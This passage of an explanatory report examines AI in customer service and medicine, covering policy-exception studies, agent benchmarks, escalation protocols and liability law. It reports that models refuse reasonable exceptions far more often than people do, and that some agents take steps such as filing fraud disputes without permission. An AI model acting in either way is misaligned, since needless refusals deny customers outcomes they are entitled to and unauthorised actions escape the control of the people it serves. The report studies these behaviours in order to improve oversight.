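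The last failure is the hardest to detect. The refusal matches its source, the assistant's confidence may be justified, and the sum is small, so triggers based on missing evidence, low confidence or value would not send the case to a person. The airline would learn of it only if the customer complained.

### How people and models respond to exceptions

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, compared how willing people and AI models are to make exceptions to a policy. They wrote ten scenarios with six versions each, most of which varied how far the request departed from the policy or how strong the reason was. In one scenario, an airline doesn't allow changes to its cheapest tickets, and a customer wants to fly home early to say goodbye to their father. Depending on the version, the father is leaving for a holiday, major surgery or a hospice, among other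 things. The researchers asked 303 US adults, recruited online, to answer yes or no to one version of each scenario and explain why. They put the same questions to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

People's answers depended on the details. About 60% would deliver a pizza to a customer 0.01 miles outside a 10-mile limit, but only 9% would do so 15 miles outside it. When flour for a friend's birthday cake cost one cent more than the friend's $10 limit, 92% would buy it. The models usually refused, no matter how small the departure from the limit. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

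In another scenario, a shop accepts returns only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. Most people (73%) would accept the return, but the models usually refused. Accepting it arguably isn't an exception, since the shirt was already torn when the customer received it. In many countries, consumer law also gives buyers a remedy for goods that arrive damaged, whatever the shop's returns policy, and an assistant that retrieves only the policy would miss this.

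Changing the prompts helped little. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap between GPT-4o mini's refusal rates and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. When GPT-4o had to judge the flour purchase by its consequences, it still refused, on the grounds that the extra cent might upset the friend.

The researchers then trained two models on people's answers to one scenario at a time. The table shows the average gap between each model's refusal rates and people's, in percentage points:

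| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models may need to learn how people decide, as well as what they decide. The GPT-4o results support this, especially since it learned from only 50 explanations per scenario, compared with 303 yes-or-no answers. But Gemini did slightly better without explanations. OpenAI's system also rejected the training data for at least half the scenarios, so the GPT-4o figures don't all cover the same scenarios.

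Because the untrained models refused so often, a model that simply became more lenient would also move closer to people's answers. The researchers checked for this and found that the trained models' refusals followed the distinctions people made between the versions. Greater leniency therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could still be a large part of it.

More importantly for anyone designing an escalation rule, participants and models in the study could only say yes or no, when the best answer for an employee is often "I'll ask my manager". The participants also weren't employees and lost nothing by being generous. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow policies more closely, and that strictness may be better where an exception has serious legal consequences.

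Training a model to grant exceptions doesn't give it the authority to do so. A company could instead use the model to predict when people would grant an exception, and escalate those cases. The errors in the table would then mostly waste a reviewer's time or leave a customer with the refusal they would have received anyway.

### Do newer models behave differently?

The study's 2026 revision includes Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Google's models were the most flexible, but still much stricter than people. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini were also strict, so better reasoning alone didn't solve the problem.

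The evidence on later models is indirect. *τ-knowledge*, a report by Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, describes how models handled simulated bank customers. When a customer became frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched for the bank's rules on escalation, while weaker models kept to their original plan. Many models also took extra steps without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. Claude Opus 4.7 did this less than Opus 4.6.

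These results suggest that some newer models are better at finding a way to reach a person, but that acting without authority is still a problem. They don't show whether a newer model would recognise a reasonable exception. A company can test this by giving its assistant past requests where experienced staff made exceptions and counting how many it refuses without escalating.

### When officials must consider an exception

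English courts have long dealt with officials who apply a policy too rigidly. In British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology, reported in 1971, a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and applied for a government grant towards them. The law let the ministry decide whether to pay, and the ministry's policy was to refuse grants for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the ministry could have a firm policy as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The company lost because the ministry had listened to its arguments.

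An official who refuses to consider any exception to a policy is "fettering" their discretion, and a court can overturn the decision. Suppose a council has discretion over hardship grants and uses an assistant that retrieves the policy and rejects everyone who doesn't meet it. If applicants have no way to reach an official who can depart from the policy, the council has probably broken the rule against fettering, even if the assistant always quotes the policy accurately.

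The council could let the assistant apply the policy to routine cases, ask each applicant whether anything about their situation is unusual, and pass the application to an official if the applicant gives a reason. An official wouldn't need to consider the other applications. The assistant shouldn't decide which reasons are good enough to pass on, because the models in the study would probably have rejected most of them. The official can still refuse, but should record why the applicant's reason didn't justify an exception.

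This rule applies only where the law gives an official a choice. In one of the study's scenarios, a family applying for food stamps earns $151 a month and the limit is $150. Most participants (79%) said they would provide the benefits immediately. But if a statute sets the limit and allows no exceptions, a real official who provided the benefits would be acting without authority, however sensible it seemed.

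The rule also doesn't normally apply to a private airline, which can choose to refuse every late request. An airline has respectable reasons to be strict, because exceptions tend to favour people who argue well, and some customers will lie if they learn that mentioning a hospice gets them a refund. It can address both concerns by asking for evidence and deciding similar cases alike. Moffatt supplied a death certificate, which an employee could have checked in a few minutes.

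### Testing whether agents follow a policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents. Each task combines a written policy, a customer database, tools for changing that database, and a simulated customer played by a language model. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes this structure in more detail. The agent talks to the customer and, depending on the policy, carries out the request, refuses it or transfers the customer to a person. Software then compares the final database with the correct one. An agent that cancels a ticket when the policy forbids it fails, even if it was polite to the customer.

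The test also measures consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. In 2024 GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks on one attempt, and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks in eight out of eight attempts. Sierra reports that leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt.

A newer version of the benchmark, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is much harder. It replaces the single policy with about 700 linked documents from an imaginary bank, and a task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of tasks. The best result was still only about 40% when models were given the right documents, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, so finding the policy is only part of the problem. GPT-5.5 later raised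 the best score without supplied documents to 37.4% on the first attempt and 20.6% for success in all four attempts, and newer models may do better.

If GPT-5.5 had the same 37.4% chance of success on every task and each attempt were independent, it would succeed in all four attempts on about 2% of tasks. The actual figure is ten times higher, so it must handle some tasks reliably and usually fail at others. A bank could use repeated tests to identify the kinds of request its agent handles reliably, and send the rest to staff.

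These tests measure whether an agent follows the policy, so they cover the first two failures in the table but not the third. An agent that made a sensible exception would fail the task unless the policy allowed that exception. An agent could therefore score highly and still show the rigidity that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found. Comparing databases also can't distinguish a flat refusal from a transfer to a person if neither changes the data, although a test can check for the transfer separately.

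There are other reasons for caution. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports criticism that the original test covers few kinds of business and that simulated customers may be more predictable than real ones. Sierra has since added domains and corrected faulty tasks in the old ones, partly in response to an audit by Amazon. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, an independent leaderboard, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

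### Who decides, and what to record

An employee should be able to grant exceptions up to a set value, and a manager larger ones. Both need enough information to judge the request, including the customer's reasons in their own words. An assistant's summary that reads "requests refund after deadline" leaves out the reasons that might justify an exception.

The assistant also has to explain why it is passing on a case. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a common format for recording work shared between people and AI agents. When an agent abstains, it gives a category, and the software escalates the case to a suitable person. Their three example categories fit the bereavement fare well:

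| Category | Example | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | The customer hasn't sent proof of the death | The customer |
| Policy conflict | One page allows claims after travel and another forbids them | Whoever is responsible for the policy |
| Limit of authority | The policy is clear, but the customer has a good reason to ask for an exception | An employee who can grant one |

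The categories help only if the agent abstains. A model that treats the rule as clear and refuses the request won't use the third category, so customers also need a way to ask for a person.

When a person changes an agent's decision, a CHAP record contains the original, the change, the person's name and reason, the policy involved and the time. It can also show whether the person changed the decision itself or only its wording. If employees often reword refusals, the company should improve the assistant's explanations, but if they often reverse refusals, the policy may be wrong. After a mistake like Air Canada's, the company could also use the records to find other customers who received the same answer.

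CHAP comes from a company, Brightbeam AI, and is still a draft without an empirical evaluation. Shahid and colleagues warn that employees' changes aren't always right, since reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent. They also advise against copying sensitive material into a permanent log, so an airline should store death certificates separately, where it can delete them.

Suppose an airline's records show that 60 customers in a month asked for the bereavement fare after an urgent flight, and employees granted 57 of the requests. At $15 each, the reviews cost $900. The person responsible for the policy could change it to accept claims made within seven days of travel if the customer booked within a day of the death. The assistant could then approve those claims, and employees would review only the unusual ones. If employees had granted only 30 of the 60, the airline would need to find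 out before changing the policy whether the cases differed or employees were judging similar cases differently.

This works only if the airline records refusals as well as exceptions, because 57 approvals could come from 60 requests or 600. It should also have an employee review a random sample of the requests that the assistant refused without escalating. Otherwise, an assistant that rarely escalates would make it look as though few customers needed an exception.

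## A missed diagnosis before mock jurors: who is held responsible

The airline was the obvious party for Moffatt to claim against, because it ran the chatbot. When a professional reviews an AI system's output and still makes a mistake, the injured person might blame the professional, the deployer or the provider. Courts have decided few negligence cases involving medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

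### The missed brain bleed

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist whom a patient's side was suing. In one case the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a version with no AI or to one of four versions with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

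| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | Half |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | One third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three quarters |

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of AI-cleared scans that contained an abnormality. Telling jurors the error rate also helped radiologists who had contradicted the AI. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI is always right until they are told otherwise. That explains the result for radiologists who disagreed with the AI better than the result for those who agreed with it. When the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, jurors who heard that the AI rarely misses one may have concluded that this bleed was hard to see.

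### Reading the scan twice

The same team used the brain bleed case again in a 2026 study in Nature Health. In the case, an AI correctly flags a CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding, and the patient receives a clot-dissolving drug and suffers irreversible brain damage. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 282 participants each read one of two versions. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist looked once without the AI's result and again with it. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

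The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so participants were responding to the difference in procedure. The 52.9% figure is close to the result without AI in the first experiment, which suggests that an independent first reading removes most of the penalty for contradicting the AI. The study can't separate the effect of reading twice from that of reading before seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

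A procedure that protects radiologists in court doesn't necessarily help patients. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that Bernstein and colleagues expect double reading to reduce automation bias, at least in theory. But in the experiment with veterinary radiologists described earlier, those who decided before seeing the AI's results did slightly worse than those who saw them from the start.

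### Following the AI as a defence

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested a case in which the patient is harmed whether or not the doctor follows the AI. A hospital's AI recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, and her doctor accepts or rejects the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. These are the average ratings:

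| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose given | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

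The patient received the same nonstandard dose in the second and third rows. Americans and German doctors rated that decision as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but the German public's ratings did not differ significantly. The German doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

The US results repeat those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). But the differences are less than one point, and every average is above the midpoint of 4, so even the doctors with the lowest ratings seemed, on balance, to have made an acceptable decision.

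### What an invented case can't show

Participants in these studies read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear the patient, the doctor and competing expert witnesses, and then argue with one another. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), though lawyers negotiate settlements partly by predicting what a jury would do.

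The share of juries that would side with a patient can also differ from the share of individuals who do. Suppose 12 jurors vote before any discussion. If each has a 56% chance of siding with the patient, a majority will side with the patient in about 56% of juries. If each has a 73% chance, that rises to about 92%. These figures aren't predictions, because real juries usually need more than a bare majority, but a moderate difference in individual votes could become a large difference in verdicts.

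All these cases also start with an injury. A radiologist who correctly overrules 50 false alarms gets no credit from a jury, because none of those patients has a reason to sue.

### Do doctors follow the AI to avoid being sued?

Grayson Baird, a co-author of both brain-bleed studies, told Penn State Health News that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI. A radiologist who wrongly overrules an alarm may face a lawsuit, while one who follows a false alarm usually just orders another test. The patient then goes through the anxiety and discomfort, and everyone shares the cost. In the stroke case, following a false alarm could do more harm, because the patient might not get the clot-dissolving drug. In the cost rule, if a radiologist follows every alarm, q equals p for false alarms, so the hospital pays for a review that corrects none of them.

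The evidence on whether doctors behave this way is mixed. In MASAI, radiologists overruled most of the AI's strongest alarms, but they weren't working under the US jury system. In the experiments on medical advice, doctors often followed wrong suggestions even though no patient could sue them, so automation bias can explain much of this behaviour even when doctors have no fear of liability.

*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. But none of these studies links a doctor's fear of being sued to how often that doctor overrules an AI. Researchers could look for a link by comparing override rates in US states with different limits on malpractice damages.

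### Who can be liable, and on what ground

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The doctor's signature shows who approved the treatment, but doesn't prove a breach. That depends on what a competent doctor would have done with the knowledge and resources available. The patient may also have claims against the deployer and the provider, depending on the country:

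| Who | Possible grounds | What the claimant would argue |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Negligence | A careful colleague would have caught the error |
| Deployer | Its staff's negligence, its own negligence, or breach of contract | An employee made the error, or the organisation chose a poor system, supervised it badly or broke a promise about how it would be used |
| Provider | Defective product, misleading claims, or breach of contract | The software was unsafe, less accurate than advertised, or not what the contract promised |

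In practice, claims against the AI provider have been hard to win. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review covering the UK and Ireland, described courts as reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant drafts treatment recommendations. It retrieves the record of a patient with severe kidney disease and the label of a drug, which warns against giving the drug to such patients. The draft recommends the drug and omits the warning. A doctor with 40 drafts to sign in an hour spends 90 seconds on this one and signs it. The drug injures the patient.

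The patient could argue that a careful doctor would have checked the kidney results before prescribing, whatever the draft said. The doctor could reply that nobody can check a label and a record properly in 90 seconds. That may not excuse the doctor, who could have refused to sign, but it strengthens the claim against the hospital, which set the pace of review. The hospital would usually be liable for its employee's negligence anyway. The claim against it would be stronger still if its own tests had shown that the assistant leaves out warnings.

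The provider's position is different because both the search and the sources were sound. The software had the warning and left it out.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In the EU, the patient may soon be able to claim compensation from the provider without proving negligence. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a later modification or update may bring one under the new rules. Member states must write the directive into national law, and only Hungary had done so by June 2026.

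The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Several provisions would help the patient in the example:

- A warning can't make a defective product safe, so a notice telling doctors to check every source wouldn't be a complete defence.
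- Foreseeable use includes predictable lapses, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A court could treat a hurried signature the same way.
- The doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the provider owes the patient. If the damages are €100,000 and a court considers the doctor 60% responsible, the patient can still claim the full €100,000 from the provider, which may then seek a contribution from others under national law.
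- The provider can't limit its liability to the patient by contract, as Doctronic's terms tried to do in Utah.

The provider's best argument may be that the assistant's draft is just information, which isn't a product. The directive wouldn't apply to the text of the drug label, for example, even if the label had been wrong. The patient could reply that the software failed to process a correct label. That seems the stronger argument, but the directive doesn't specifically address text written by AI. It also doesn't specify how often an assistant may omit a warning before it counts as defective.

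A patient can't easily show what happened inside an AI system, so courts can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the patient only needs to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The provider can rebut either presumption. In the example, a log showing that the assistant had retrieved the label would be valuable evidence for the patient.

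A hospital can also count as a manufacturer if it develops an assistant for its own use. A company can too if it sells another firm's assistant under its own name, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. A deployer that retunes an assistant may therefore take on a provider's liability as well as its own.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the data exclusion as limited to data used exclusively for work, but the directive's preamble also excludes data used partly for work.

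The directive does not cover purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination. A patient harmed by the wrong drug could claim under it, but a wrongly refused borrower, a customer charged the full airfare and PocketOS could not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that lose their users' money. Anyone the directive excludes would need another legal ground, such as contract or data protection law.

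The directive also leaves national negligence law in place, including for doctors and hospitals that only use an assistant. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill gaps in the existing rules but withdrew it in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). In October 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving such rules.

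### What US medical boards expect

State medical boards in the US license and discipline doctors but don't decide compensation. In April 2024 their national federation, the FSMB, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, under which the doctor is "ultimately responsible" for using AI and accountable for any harm. The FSMB expects doctors to have a reason for following an AI's recommendation and to document their reasons for departing from it. Following the AI without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

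This could counteract the incentive that the mock jurors create. They mainly penalised doctors for rejecting advice, while a board that applied the guidance would also question a doctor who accepted advice without thinking. In the example, "the assistant recommended it" would not be an adequate reason. But under the guidance, the reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the AI would breach the standard of care, so a doctor choosing between two acceptable treatments could find agreeing easier to justify than disagreeing.

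The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, objects to the emphasis on the individual. In Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA argued for "shared liability". According to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, the AMA holds that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk of poor AI performance. The AMA has an interest in reducing doctors' liability, but the principle is reasonable because a provider or a large hospital can test an assistant on 10,000 past cases and a doctor can't.

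The FSMB asks hospitals to train doctors, give them performance reports on each AI tool and review the tools regularly, but medical boards have no general power to discipline a hospital or a software company. In May 2026 the FSMB set up a group to study AI that works with little or no supervision by a doctor (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). In systems like Utah's, there may be no individual doctor to hold responsible for a decision.

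### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology instead of the person.

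One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators estimated it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks. Journalists still blamed human error in early headlines.

Elish also describes a counterexample. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the case, and the operators could not have seen the malfunction. She is writing about public blame, not legal liability, and a few well-known accidents can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

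The mock-juror studies partly support her. In Bernstein's first experiment, participants blamed the radiologist most when the AI had caught the missed bleed, but that radiologist could have looked at the scan again and had real control over the outcome. When the AI also missed the bleed, blame didn't increase. However, participants judged only the radiologist and couldn't assign any blame to the hospital or the provider.

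In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 US participants divided fault in two scenarios among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. A third of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. The AI's share often went to the user and the victim, which is close to what Elish predicts. A court that tells jurors not to assign fault to the AI could therefore also remind them to consider who built and deployed it.

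Others want one named person to be responsible, because a client may otherwise get nothing while everyone involved blames someone else. Elish herself mentions this difficulty, as "the problem of many hands". The client can question a named person, who also has a strong reason to check the work. California's citation rule for lawyers is based on this idea.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. A hospital can name one doctor who must explain a decision to the patient, and the law can still make the hospital and the provider pay for their own failures. The patient shouldn't have to work out who caused the error before anyone answers for it. But naming someone protects patients and clients only if that person can stop a bad decision. A lawyer can refuse to file a brief with an unchecked citation, but the doctor in the example may be unable to slow down without leaving other patients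 waiting.

### When it is fair to hold the reviewer responsible

For responsibility to be fair, a reviewer needs enough time, the relevant evidence, the competence to judge it and the power to refuse. If one of these is missing, more of the responsibility should go to whoever failed to provide it:

| The reviewer needs | In the prescribing example | Who is responsible if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
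| Time | Enough to compare the draft with the label and the kidney results | The hospital, which set the pace |
| Evidence | The warning itself, and access to the full record | The provider if the screen hides it, the hospital if it restricts access |
| Competence | Knowledge of the drug and of the mistakes this assistant makes | The hospital if it didn't train the doctor, the provider if it withheld test results |
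| Power to refuse | Freedom to reject or delay a draft without a penalty | The hospital, if it penalises delays |

This is a standard of fairness, and a court may apply a different one. The EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI applies a similar principle inside those companies. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company that makes people responsible for managing serious risks must also give them staff, money, information and computing power.

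A reviewer who has all four and signs without looking deserves much of the blame. A hospital needs records to tell that reviewer from one who had no real chance to check. It should keep the same kind of records an insurer needs to defend its denials, and also record what the screen showed and how many other cases were waiting. It should also give doctors a way to report that they can't review safely at the required pace. If the hospital receives such a report and keeps the quota at 40 drafts an hour, it has knowingly accepted the risk, and the doctor's signature shouldn't shift responsibility for that risk to the doctor.
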